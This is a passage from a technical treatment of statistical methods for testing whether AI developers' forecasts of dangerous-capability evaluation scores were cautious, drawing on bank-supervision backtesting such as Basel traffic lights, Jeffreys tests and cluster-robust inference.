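In the twelve-pair example, weighting by model can change the mean much more than weighting by subject. If cybersecurity counts three times as much as each of the other suites, the mean moves from −4.0 to −4.1. If model D has half the total weight and the other nine pairs share the rest equally, the mean rises to −2.0, and if model D has three-quarters, the mean is zero. With half the weight on model D, Tasche's approximation gives z = −1.65 and a p-value just under 0.05. Using the effective sample size of 9 instead of 12 raises the p-value to 0.077.

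The developer knows most about what its models could do, but it benefits from a good record, and if it chose the weights, it could give little weight to the subjects it finds hardest to forecast. A regulator has less to gain from a particular verdict but may know less about which abilities lead to harm. A panel of outside specialists could set the weights for each subject, and the regulator could decide how much extra weight to give the newest models.

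Equal weights aren't neutral, because they favor whichever domain has the most test suites. If testers run three cybersecurity suites and one biology suite, cybersecurity counts three times as much. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found a similar effect inside benchmarks, where each subject's weight depends on its number of questions. They examined 19 benchmarks with 36 models and removed overly similar questions, cutting the most from benchmarks where performance was least even across subjects. Scores often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge, but stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a reading test.

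An analyst can narrow the dispute by reporting how far the weights could move before the verdict changed. For the twelve pairs, the forecasts pass at 5% as long as model D, the newest, has no more than about half the weight. A reader who thinks it deserves 80% can see that the forecasts would then fail.

### Noise within a single score

Tasche also objects that the basic test accounts for chance in which loans are sampled but ignores that each loan's loss is itself partly random. *Variance expansion* adds this randomness. It first adjusts the predictions so that their weighted average equals the average result, as the null hypothesis requires. For each draw, it picks a loan, generates a random loss centered on that loan's adjusted prediction, and subtracts this from the loss that occurred. The average of n such draws is one simulated mean, and the p-value again depends on how many simulated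 means are at least as low as the observed one.

If θᵢ is the adjusted prediction for loan i, the variance of each draw rises by

v × Σwᵢθᵢ(1 − θᵢ)

where v is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how random each outcome is. In the loan example, this raises the bootstrap p-value of the exposure-weighted test from 0.001 to 0.016. The evidence for prudence is weaker but still passes at 5%. With the other method of weighting, the p-value goes from 0.070 to 0.114.

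For an AI test, v is about 1/N, because the variance of a score on N independent pass-or-fail tasks is at most about θ(1 − θ)/N. Tasche estimates v from how much the results vary between loans. Doing the same for AI would be a serious mistake, because most of the variation between scores comes from some suites being harder than others. Suppose the twelve results average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Tasche's formula gives v = 0.16, which raises the p-value for the twelve pairs from 0.0001 to about 0.23. If each suite has 400 tasks, using 1/N gives v = 0.0025 and a p-value of about 0.0008.

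Even the smaller correction may count the same noise twice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from randomness in the model's answers, and the observed spread of question scores already includes both. By the same reasoning, luck in a test run has already changed d, so the spread of the differences already includes that luck. Variance expansion seems most useful for checking whether a verdict would hold if there were more noise than appears in the data, a reasonable check when there are only a few pairs.

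The two sources of noise need different remedies. Suppose a suite has 100 questions, spread evenly in difficulty from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. If the model answers each question once, the standard error of the score is 5 points, and randomness in the answers causes two-thirds of the variance. With four answers per question, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, but more repetition can't take it below 2.9, because the rest comes from having only 100 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also warns against trying to reduce the noise by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. Doing so changes the behavior being tested and can turn noise that repetition would reduce into noise that it can't.

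Rerunning a suite can also make a score look more certain than it is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that a model that always gives the same answers would show no variation between runs, even though another 100 equally good questions could easily produce a score 5 points higher or lower. If the developer forecast the score on a fixed, known set of tasks, only the randomness of the answers counts as noise, because the choice of tasks adds no error to the forecast. If it forecast an ability, such as skill at finding software flaws, the randomness of the answers and the choice of tasks both count.

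Small suites need more care, and suites that test the most dangerous abilities are often small because experts have to write the tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that both the usual formula and the percentile bootstrap understate the uncertainty of a score. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a suite, both methods give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model were certain to fail every such task. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0% to 16%. A developer that forecast a 5% success rate could take the score of zero as proof that its forecast was cautious, although a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 20 tasks about one time in eight.

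Neither resampling pairs nor variance expansion can detect an error that all the pairs share. Testers often use a language model to grade answers, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that ordinary error bars leave out the effects of which model does the grading and how its instructions are worded. As the number of graded answers grows, these error bars shrink around a value that may be wrong. If a strict grader took 3 points off every score in the twelve-pair example, the true mean difference would be −1 instead of −4, and every resample would have the same error. Testers can check for a grading error by having a second model, or people, regrade some of the answers. Questions written from one template cause a related problem, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that intervals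 that ignore such shared origins can be far too narrow.

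## Testing upper bounds and stated probabilities

A 90% upper bound on a test score is a promise that no more than one result in ten will be higher. An analyst can test the promise by counting exceedances. If the n bounds are independent and each result has a chance α of exceeding its bound, the number of exceedances follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The p-value for x exceedances is the chance of x or more:

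p = Σ (n choose k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = x to n

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, was among the first to study tests of this kind for banks.

Suppose the forecasts in the twelve-pair example had been 90% upper bounds. Three results, all from model D, exceeded them. If the true exceedance rate were 10%, the probability of three or more exceedances in twelve would be 0.11. This is the p-value, and the test does not reject the bounds. A fourth exceedance would have lowered the p-value to 0.026.

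The null hypothesis in this version is that the bounds are sound, as in the ECB's t-test, and with twelve pairs the test rarely rejects it. If results exceed the bounds 20% of the time, twice the stated rate, the chance of seeing the four exceedances needed for rejection is only 21%. At three times the stated rate, the chance is 51%. The calculation also treats the three exceedances as independent, which is doubtful when they all come from one model.

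Weak elicitation affects this test too. If better tools had raised every score in the example by 5 points, one more result from each of models B and C would have exceeded its bound. That would make five of the twelve results above their bounds, for a p-value of 0.004.

### How long a clean record has to be

If the developer has to prove that its bounds hold, the null hypothesis becomes an exceedance rate of α or more, and only a low count can refute it. The best possible record has no exceedances at all. The chance of such a record is (1 − α)ⁿ if the true rate is α, and for α = 10% this first falls below 5% at n = 29. For a rate of 5%, the developer needs 59 clean cases. Turning the formula around gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves open, with 95% confidence:

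upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent cases, no exceedances | Upper limit on the exceedance rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |

A developer that has published one bound for each of four models, and seen all four hold, therefore cannot rule out that its bounds fail half the time. If one result exceeds its bound, the number of cases needed to meet the 10% standard rises from 29 to 46, and if two do, it rises to 61.

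AI researchers already report limits like these for other kinds of clean record. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, pressured models to meet performance targets in 40 scenarios and checked whether they took unethical or illegal shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.7 took none, but the upper limit on its failure rate was still 8.81% using a two-sided interval. The one-sided formula above would give 7.2%. Each scenario ran in two versions, which count as one case in these calculations. Counting all 80 runs as independent would have nearly halved the limit.

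As with the reversed t-test, the burden of proof makes this test hard for accurate forecasters to pass. A developer whose 90% bounds hold exactly 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 29 cases without an exceedance, compared with 56% for a developer that labels its 98% bounds as 90% bounds.

### The Basel traffic lights

Bank supervisors have used exceedance counts since the 1990s, with a compromise between the two presumptions. The Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, set it out in 1996 in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*. Supervisors count how often a bank's losses exceeded its daily value-at-risk limit, set at the 1% level, over the latest 250 trading days (about a year). Up to four exceedances put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (called amber in the current rules), and ten or more in the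 red zone.

The committee used three zones because no single cutoff worked. A low cutoff fails too many sound models, and a high one passes too many bad ones. The error rates in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* imply these chances of landing in each zone:

| True share of days covered | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
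| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank that exceeds its limit at twice the intended rate still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. A sound model almost never lands in the red zone, so a red result is strong evidence of a problem. Under the 1996 framework, a bank in the yellow zone is presumed to need more capital unless it can show that its model is fundamentally sound. The bank therefore bears the burden of proof only after it has exceeded its limit often enough to raise some doubt about its model.

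Small differences in coverage can correspond to large differences in the bounds. The Basel Committee points out that if losses follow a normal distribution, a bound that covers 99% of days is nearly 25% higher than one that covers 97%. For AI forecasts with normally distributed errors, the margin above the expected score must be about 50% larger for a 90% bound than for an 80% bound.

The penalties are substantial. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from 2023, sets one multiplier in the capital requirement at 1.5 in the green zone, raises it from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and sets it at 2 in the red zone. A supervisor can also forbid the bank to use its model.

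### What carries over to AI

Several of the procedural rules for banks would suit AI developers with little change. If a bank can't produce its loss or its limit for a given day, that day counts as an exceedance. The same rule would stop a developer from improving its record by leaving a model untested. Banks must also document and explain every exceedance, which is easy when there are only a few.

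Another rule deals with a problem much like the elicitation gap. Banks calculate each day's result twice, once from their actual gains or losses and once as if they had held the previous evening's positions unchanged. They count exceedances both ways, and the higher count determines the zone. An AI evaluator could likewise score a model once under the conditions the forecast specified and once with the best elicitation available, then use the higher count. In the twelve-pair example with a 5-point gap, the counts would be three and five, so the evaluator would use five.

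The committee's test uses 250 observations, which would take a developer almost 28 years to collect at nine pairs a year. Its guidance also gives a rule for setting the zones with smaller samples. Yellow starts at the lowest number of exceedances for which a sound model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and red starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. With twelve 99% bounds, one exceedance would be yellow and three would be red. But bounds that held only 95% of the time would still have a 54% chance of producing no exceedances, so a green result would be little evidence that the bounds were sound.

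A short record gives a more powerful test if the developer states less extreme bounds, because power depends mostly on how many exceedances a sound forecaster would expect. That number is 2.5 both for 250 days at 99% and for 25 pairs at 90%. The yellow zone starts at five exceedances in both cases, and the error rates are similar. With 25 pairs, a sound forecaster has a 10% chance of leaving the green zone, and one with twice the promised exceedance rate has a 42% chance of staying in it. With twelve pairs at 90%, the yellow zone runs from three to five exceedances, so the developer in the example would have to explain itself. But a 90% bound allows one exceedance in ten, which may be too many for a suite on biological weapons. The Basel Committee faced the same choice and kept the 99% level, though it acknowledged the argument that lower percentiles are easier to estimate reliably.

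Banks also have portfolios in which almost nobody defaults, and these resemble the AI case more closely than daily trading does. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) acknowledges that comparing estimates with outcomes may not provide strong evidence for these portfolios. It suggests pooling data with other banks, merging similar categories, comparing the estimates with outside ratings or expert judgment, and using an estimate's upper bound when the estimate itself is too unreliable to use directly.

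Pooling is the most promising of these for AI. Six developers with nine pairs each would supply 54 a year, and the EU's AI Office could collect them. But a pooled test can hide differences between developers. If results exceed the bounds 10% of the time at five developers and 40% at the sixth, the pooled rate is 15%, which looks like a mild fault in everyone's forecasts. Pooling can show whether the industry tends to forecast low, but it is a poor basis for giving any one company a narrower safety margin.

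### Probabilities of crossing a threshold

A developer may instead state the probability that a model will cross a capability threshold, as Anthropic did in 2024. These probabilities will differ from model to model, so the ordinary binomial distribution doesn't fit. The number of crossings follows a *Poisson-binomial* distribution, which describes a sum of independent events with unequal chances. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, give the formula:

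P(X = k) = Σ over every set A of k events of [ Π pᵢ for i in A × Π (1 − pⱼ) for j not in A ]

In words, the analyst lists every way in which exactly k of the events could happen, works out the chance of each and adds them up. The expected number of crossings is Σpᵢ, and the variance is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For a long list of forecasts it is quicker to add them one at a time. Each new forecast p turns the old probabilities into new ones by the rule

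P_new(k) = (1 − p) × P_old(k) + p × P_old(k − 1)

Suppose a developer gives four models a 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% chance of crossing a threshold. The expected number of crossings is 0.75, and the chances are 41.0% for none, 44.3% for one, 13.2% for two, 1.3% for three and 0.04% for four. If two models cross, the one-sided p-value is 0.146, which is weak evidence that the probabilities were too low. If three cross, the p-value is 0.014.

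A binomial test using the average probability of 18.75% gives 0.162 for two crossings, close to the exact answer. Tang and Tang cite Hoeffding's result that, for a given expected number of events, the distribution is most spread out when all the chances are equal. So when the count is at least one away from its expected value, using the average never makes the evidence look stronger than it is, whichever null hypothesis the analyst is testing.

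A more serious weakness is that the test uses only the total number of models that crossed. If the two that crossed were the ones given a 5% and a 10% chance, the p-value is still 0.146, even though the probability of both crossing was only 0.5%. An analyst who worries about overconfident low probabilities should plan a separate test of them before seeing the results.

Here too, it takes many forecasts to show that a developer's probabilities were not too low. If none of the four models crosses, the p-value against the claim that the probabilities were too low is 0.41. Fourteen forecasts of 20% with no crossings would be enough to reject that claim at the 5% level.

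### The Jeffreys test

The ECB uses a different method to test the stated probability that a borrower will default. Banks sort borrowers into grades, each with one stated probability, and run a *Jeffreys test* on every grade and on the whole portfolio. The null hypothesis is that the stated probability is higher than the true one, so the bank's estimate again stands unless there is strong evidence that it is too low. According to the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024), large banks still had to report validation results for all their approved models in 2024.

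The test is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a distribution of belief about the true rate and updates it with the data. The starting distribution is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, a standard choice for someone with no prior information. After D defaults among N borrowers, it becomes a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The p-value is the share of this distribution below the stated probability PD:

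p = F(PD; D + ½, N − D + ½)

where F is the cumulative distribution function. If a developer gave each of twelve models a 10% chance of crossing a threshold and three crossed, the p-value is F(0.10; 3.5, 9.5) = 0.056.

The exact binomial test gives 0.11 for the same data, twice as much. Tasche notes that the two tests usually agree in practice unless there are very few defaults, but AI records will have very few crossings for years. The Jeffreys test needs less evidence to find that probabilities were too low, which favors safety, but it also needs less evidence to clear a developer. After four cases without a crossing, it puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at 36%, compared with 53% from the exact formula. The 17-point difference comes from the starting distribution, not from anything the developer has shown. The exact test therefore seems better for clearing a developer, while the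 Jeffreys test is reasonable for raising an alarm.

Both tests assume independent events. *Validation of Default Probabilities* shows, with real data, that ignoring correlation between cases can lead a tester to reject forecasts that perform well.

### Dates that have not arrived

Timeline forecasts are harder to score because many of the events won't have happened when the analyst runs the test. Medical researchers call such cases *censored*. If a patient is still healthy when a study ends, the researchers have no relapse date, but they know the patient didn't relapse before then.

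Leaving out unresolved forecasts biases the test toward finding that developers' dates were too late. Suppose several developers have made 25 forecasts, each giving a 20% chance of a crossing by the start of 2028 and a median date in 2030. If the forecasts are exactly right, about five crossings will have happened by the start of 2028, all before the median date. A sign test on those five alone gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, and wrongly rejects sound forecasts. The other 20 forecasts are evidence against that result, because their crossings had not happened by the start of 2028.

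To correct this, the analyst fixes an audit date in advance and converts each forecast into a probability of a crossing by that date. The analyst then compares the total number of crossings with the total expected from these probabilities, using the Poisson-binomial distribution if the probabilities differ between forecasts. Here, the chance of five or more crossings in 25 is 58%, so the result gives no evidence that the dates were too late.

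*Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (Ratti, Perlino and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distribution to predict how many more patients will have a relapse or other event by a later date, and applies it to a childhood leukemia trial. It has to estimate each patient's probability from a fitted model and allow for errors in the estimates. Someone testing an AI developer's forecasts can skip that step because the developer has stated the probabilities.

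Their formula also covers a second audit. Let S(t) be the probability that a crossing has not happened by time t. If it has not happened by an audit at time t, the chance that it happens in the following period of length Δ is

1 − S(t + Δ) / S(t)

Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of a crossing by the end of 2027 and a 65% chance by the end of 2028. If 2027 passes without one, the chance for 2028 is 1 − 0.35/0.70, or 50%. Using 65% for 2028 would count 2027's risk again and make the developer look more cautious than it was. Repeated audits also need their own correction.

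This method requires a probability distribution. If a developer gives only a median date, the analyst can wait until that date has passed and then check whether a model crossed the threshold before it. This rule is fair because the forecast date determines when each forecast is counted, but it is slow. If the median date is 2032 and a model crosses the threshold in 2027, the miss won't be counted for another five years. The count should also include forecasts whose date has passed without a crossing. Those dates were too early, and so erred on the safe side, though the size of the error isn't known yet.

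A crossing is also dated by the test that finds it, which may come after the model gained the ability. If testers find the crossing in July and the previous test was in January, it could have happened at any time in between, so a forecast of April may have been early or late. Poor elicitation can delay the finding further and make the forecast look more cautious than it was.

Some forecasts will never resolve because the developer cancels the model, redefines the risk tier or stops running the test. Clinical trials also lose patients, and Ratti and colleagues assume that, among similar patients, dropping out is unrelated to when the event would have happened. That assumption is hard to make about a developer that chooses its own tests, because it might drop one when a crossing looks close. The Basel rule for missing results would count every abandoned forecast as a crossing, which is unfair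 to a developer that never built the model. A fairer approach is to run the statistical test of the forecasts twice, counting the abandoned ones once as crossings and once as non-crossings. If the results differ, the record isn't enough to clear the developer until someone runs the missing capability tests.

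## When pairs share a model, a suite or a forecaster

The paired t-test's p-value of 0.002 for the twelve-pair example assumes that the twelve differences are independent. They clearly aren't, because each model's three differences lie within 2 points of each other. Anyone who had seen model D's cybersecurity result could have guessed that its other two results would also exceed their forecasts.

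Dependence within a pair is useful because the suite's difficulty cancels out of d. But when pairs depend on each other, so that one difference helps to predict another, the second adds less new information, and the usual formula gives a standard error and a p-value that are too small. A group of pairs whose differences tend to move together is a *cluster*.

### Where the dependence comes from

The difference for model i on suite j can be split into parts:

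dᵢⱼ = μ + c + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the long-run average difference, and eᵢⱼ is luck that affects only one pair. The other three parts affect many pairs at once.

The surprise about a model is aᵢ. If a new training method works better than the developer expected, the model will probably beat its forecasts on every suite. The surprise about a suite is bⱼ. A broken tool lowers every model's score on that suite, and questions that have leaked into the training data raise every score. The remaining part, c, is an error shared by all the forecasts, such as a trend line that was too steep.

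Forecasts from the same forecaster can also form a cluster. Zhang and colleagues asked each AI researcher in their survey for several dates or probabilities. To estimate the uncertainty of the group's forecast, they resampled the forecasters 10,000 times, keeping each person's answers together. If a developer makes all its forecasts with one method, they form a single cluster.

A large aᵢ is likely if some general ability raises all of a model's scores together, and there is good evidence that this happens. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variance. That share was 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded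 Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, and 65.6% in an earlier study cited in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across languages, attributes 66.7% of the variance on language-understanding tests to which model took the test.

Suites on similar subjects can be even more closely related. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor across benchmarks, but that factor did not fully explain the dependence between questions that test the same mathematical ability.

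Krakauer warns that some of the correlation arises because models have improved at everything over time. The correlation may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, the main factor's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models built for step-by-step reasoning arrived. But the later group contains only four models.

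These are correlations between scores, but the test depends on correlations between forecasting errors. A forecaster who sees a general improvement coming removes most of it from d. Suppose scores have a variance of 400, of which 360 comes from general ability and 40 from skills specific to one suite. If the forecaster predicts 95% of the general variance and half of the specific variance, the differences have a variance of 38, with 18 from general ability and 20 from specific skills. Two differences from the same model then have a correlation of 18/38, or 0.47, although the scores have a correlation of 0.90. A forecaster who understood the suites perfectly but misjudged the strength of each model would produce differences with a correlation close to 1. The analyst therefore has to estimate the correlation from the differences.

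### How much twelve pairs are worth

Suppose a developer has m differences for one model, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by m² gives the variance of their mean:

Var(mean) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the differences were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets, the *design effect*, shows how many times larger it really is. Averaging over several independent models with m suites each reduces both variances equally, so the design effect stays the same. The effective sample size of n pairs is

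n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) call the same expression the "Moulton factor" in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists. They warn that even a tiny correlation can cause serious mistakes when clusters are large, because the expression multiplies the correlation by (m − 1).

An analyst can estimate ρ by comparing the variation between models with the variation within them. In the twelve-pair example, the four model means are −8, −5, −5 and +2, and their variance is 18. Multiplying by three suites gives 54. The variance within each model is 1. The estimate is then

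ρ = (54 − 1) / (54 + 2 × 1) = 0.95

The design effect is 2.89, so the twelve pairs carry about as much information as 4.1 independent ones. Four models are too few to estimate ρ precisely, but this hardly affects the effective sample size. If the errors are normal, a 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from 0.75 to almost 1, which gives an effective sample size between 4.0 and 4.8.

Adding more suites would barely help. With 30 suites for each model, the developer would have 120 pairs, but they would provide only as much information as about 4.2 independent pairs. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of models divided by ρ, however many suites the developer adds.

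Counts of exceedances have the same problem. Treating the twelve forecasts as 90% upper bounds gave a 0.11 chance of three or more exceedances, assuming independence. If a model's three results always exceeded their bounds together or not at all, the record would amount to one exceedance among four models, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34.

### Testing the model means

The simplest way to allow for clusters is to average each model's differences and run the t-test on the averages. The mean is still −4.0, but its standard error is now √(18/4), or 2.12, instead of 1.13:

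t = −4.0 / 2.12 = −1.89

Four models give three degrees of freedom, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires t below −2.35 instead of −1.80. The p-value is 0.078 instead of 0.002.

The upper 95% confidence bound on the mean difference is now +1.0, so the data no longer rule out forecasts that are slightly too low on average. When the pairs counted as independent, the data supported a margin of almost 2 points. The data also give no grounds for rejecting the ECB's presumption that the forecasts are prudent (p = 0.92).

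This t-test assumes that the four averages are independent draws from a normal distribution. Four averages are too few to check this, and model D's looks like an outlier. The averages may also not be independent if they come from successive models by one developer.

The right cluster may also be larger than a single model. Suppose models A and B were two versions of one base model, and C and D two versions of another. The averages for the two families would be −6.5 and −1.5, the standard error would rise to 2.5, and the p-value would be 0.18. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a cautious rule of thumb of choosing the level of clustering that gives the largest standard error. For forecasts, this rule makes it harder both to clear a developer under the reversed null and to raise an alarm under the ECB's null.

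### Why the methods disagree with four models

| Method | p-value with twelve independent pairs | p-value with four models |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 0.002 | 0.078 |
| t-test corrected for skewness | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| Sign-flip test | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.0003 | 0.035 |
| Shifted bootstrap | 0.0000008 | 0.004 |

A *sign-flip test* assumes that surprises are distributed symmetrically around zero, so a model whose differences were −9, −7 and −8 was equally likely to produce +9, +7 and +8. The analyst flips all three signs together, which preserves the correlation within the model. With four models, there are 2⁴, or 16, possible sign patterns. Only two, the actual pattern and the one in which model D is also negative, give a mean of −4 or lower, so the p-value is 2/16.

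*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) shows that when the symmetry holds, such tests never reject a true null hypothesis more often than the significance level allows, however small the sample. But with four models the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a developer couldn't pass at the 5% level even if its forecasts were far too high for all four. With five models, the minimum falls to 0.031. Symmetry is also doubtful when the differences are as skewed as these.

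The bootstrap versions draw four models with replacement and keep each model's three pairs together. There are 256 possible ordered resamples, and the percentile method counts those with a mean of zero or higher. These are the nine that include model D at least three times and never include model A, which gives 9/256, or 0.035. The method is even more optimistic than it was with twelve pairs, because resampling four models understates the spread of the mean by 13% instead of 4%.

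The shifted bootstrap counts resamples with a mean of −8 (twice the observed mean) or lower. Only one of the 256 possible resamples qualifies, the one that draws model A four times, so the p-value is 1/256. As before, model D's high result makes the evidence for caution look stronger under this method.

The studentized bootstrap, which did best on skewed data in larger samples, errs in the opposite direction and gives a p-value of 0.32. Whenever a resample leaves out model D, the remaining models look so alike that the standard error is tiny or zero, and t* is even lower than the observed t. The p-value is the chance that a resample leaves out model D, (3/4)⁴.

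The p-values range from 0.004 to 0.32, so whether the result is significant depends on the method. The t-test on the model means seems the best main test, with the skewness correction and the sign-flip test as checks. None of these three gives a significant result at the 5% level. The two methods that do are the most likely to overstate the evidence when there are few clusters.

### Corrections and their limits

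*Cluster-robust standard errors* add the products of differences within each cluster to the ordinary variance formula. The version in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a standard error of 1.87 for the twelve pairs. With the normal distribution, the p-value is 0.016, far below the 0.078 from the t-test on the model means. This version suits benchmarks with hundreds of clusters, but it omits two adjustments that matter with only four: multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and using the t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. With both adjustments, the standard version of the formula gives the same result as the t-test on the model means.

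When clusters differ in size, MacKinnon and colleagues prefer a *jackknife* version, which recalculates the mean with each cluster left out in turn. It gives the same standard error here because every model has three pairs, but the recalculated means show how much the result depends on a single model. The mean is −6.0 without model D and −2.7 without model A.

No fixed number of clusters makes these corrections reliable. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the most common version can work fairly well with 20 clusters in favorable cases and fail with 200 in unfavorable ones. It performs especially badly when cluster sizes are very unequal. In one simulation they cite, one of 201 clusters contained half the observations, and a test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis almost 50% of the time. A developer that tested its newest model on 50 suites and each earlier one on three would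 have a similar imbalance, though averaging each model's results first would give every model equal weight.

They also recommend running a *wild cluster bootstrap* in nearly all cases. The analyst imposes the null hypothesis, randomly picks +1 or −1 for each cluster, multiplies all the cluster's errors by it, and recalculates the t-statistic. For a simple mean with equal clusters, this amounts to the sign-flip test, with the same 16 patterns and p-value of 0.125. With so few patterns, it matters more than usual whether the p-value counts the observed statistic itself. MacKinnon and colleagues' formula counts only strictly more extreme statistics, which would give 0.0625 here and exactly zero if all four models had scored below their forecasts.

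One remedy is to draw the multipliers from six values instead of two, which raises the number of patterns to 1,296. The p-value for the example is then about 0.09. More patterns make the possible p-values more closely spaced, but the evidence still comes from four models.

The wild cluster bootstrap can also fail if clusters are extremely uneven. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that it gives wrong answers, even in very large samples, in a setting where the cluster totals have infinite variance. Test scores are bounded, so this would matter only if the number of suites per model varied enormously.

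A *hierarchical model* treats each model's average difference as a draw from one distribution and the results on its suites as scattered around that average. It pulls unusual averages toward the rest, more strongly the noisier they are. Here it would move model D's average only from +2 to about +1.9, because the results on its three suites are so close together.

The difficulty is estimating how much the averages vary from model to model. A Bayesian analysis needs a starting distribution for that standard deviation, and four models are too few to override it. If every value of the standard deviation's logarithm is equally likely at the start, the probability that the true mean is zero or higher is 0.078, like the t-test's p-value. If every value of the standard deviation itself is equally likely, the probability is 0.13. An analyst who was sure that the standard deviation was 3 points would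 get 0.004. MacKinnon and colleagues also object that a model with one constant correlation inside each cluster is almost certainly too simple, because a shared surprise usually affects some observations more than others.

Bowyer and colleagues provide the best argument for hierarchical models. In their simulations of small tests with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage. The ordinary and cluster-robust intervals were too narrow. But in the main comparison, the Bayesian model used the same distributions that had generated the data, an advantage no analyst of real forecasts will have.

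### Clustering by model and by suite

Averaging by model allows for aᵢ but ignores bⱼ. Suppose a broken tool lowered all four cybersecurity results in the example by 12 points. The mean difference would drop from −4 to −8, while the spread between models would stay the same. The t-test on the model means would then give a p-value of 0.016, so the tool failure would make the forecasts look conservative.

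*Two-way clustering* allows for both kinds of surprise. It calculates the variance of the mean with the models as clusters, then with the suites as clusters, and adds the two. Each pair's own variance appears in both parts, so the formula subtracts it once:

V = V_model + V_suite − V_pair

For the original data, this is 4.50 + 0.02 − 1.29 = 3.23, so the standard error is 1.80. Clustering by model alone gave 2.12, so accounting for another source of error has made the evidence look stronger. The suite averages happen to lie within half a point of each other, which makes V_suite almost zero, but the formula still subtracts all of V_pair. In other data sets the total can be negative.

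MacKinnon and colleagues mention leaving out the last term, which is valid in large samples under some assumptions and gives a standard error of 2.13 here. With only three suites, a cautious analyst would use two degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.10. With the broken tool, the same method gives a standard error of 4.64 and a p-value of 0.11, so the tool failure no longer clears the developer. The theory behind two-way clustering was still under development when MacKinnon and colleagues wrote, and three suites are too few to estimate V_suite well. It would probably be more useful to investigate any suite on which all the models missed their forecasts in the same direction.

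### Errors that every forecast shares

No correction of this kind can detect c, just as resampling can't detect a grader who is too strict with every answer. If one mistaken assumption raises all the forecasts by 5 points, the mean difference falls by 5 points, but the variation around it doesn't change.

Whether a shared error matters depends on the claim. If the developer's method always adds 5 points, those points are part of the caution the test is meant to measure. But if the forecasts were high because algorithms happened to improve slowly over the period, the developer was lucky, and its next forecasts may be too low. Suppose it had 100 independent models with a mean difference of −4 and the same spread as in the example. The standard error would be 0.42, and t would be −9.4. If the shared error could also have moved the mean up or down by about 3 points, the true standard error would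 be √(0.42² + 3²), or 3.03, and t would be only −1.3. Forecasting another thousand models with the same assumption wouldn't reduce the 3 points.

Only outside information can separate c from μ. For errors in grading, people can regrade a sample of the answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using that sample to estimate the AI grader's bias and correct the full results. This step is worth taking even when the grader agrees strongly with people. In the paper's simulations, for many common measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

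The best outside information for forecasts would come from people who used different methods and assumptions. Without it, an analyst can at least state how large a shared error would have to be to change the verdict.

### What AI evaluators do now

AI researchers have mostly studied clusters of questions inside a benchmark, where there are far more clusters than a developer has models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* drew the field's attention to cluster-robust standard errors in 2024. Its most striking example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of 9.3, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into ten languages. It was only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test, so a shared source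 doesn't always make much difference. The software *evalci* (2026) does these paired and clustered calculations.

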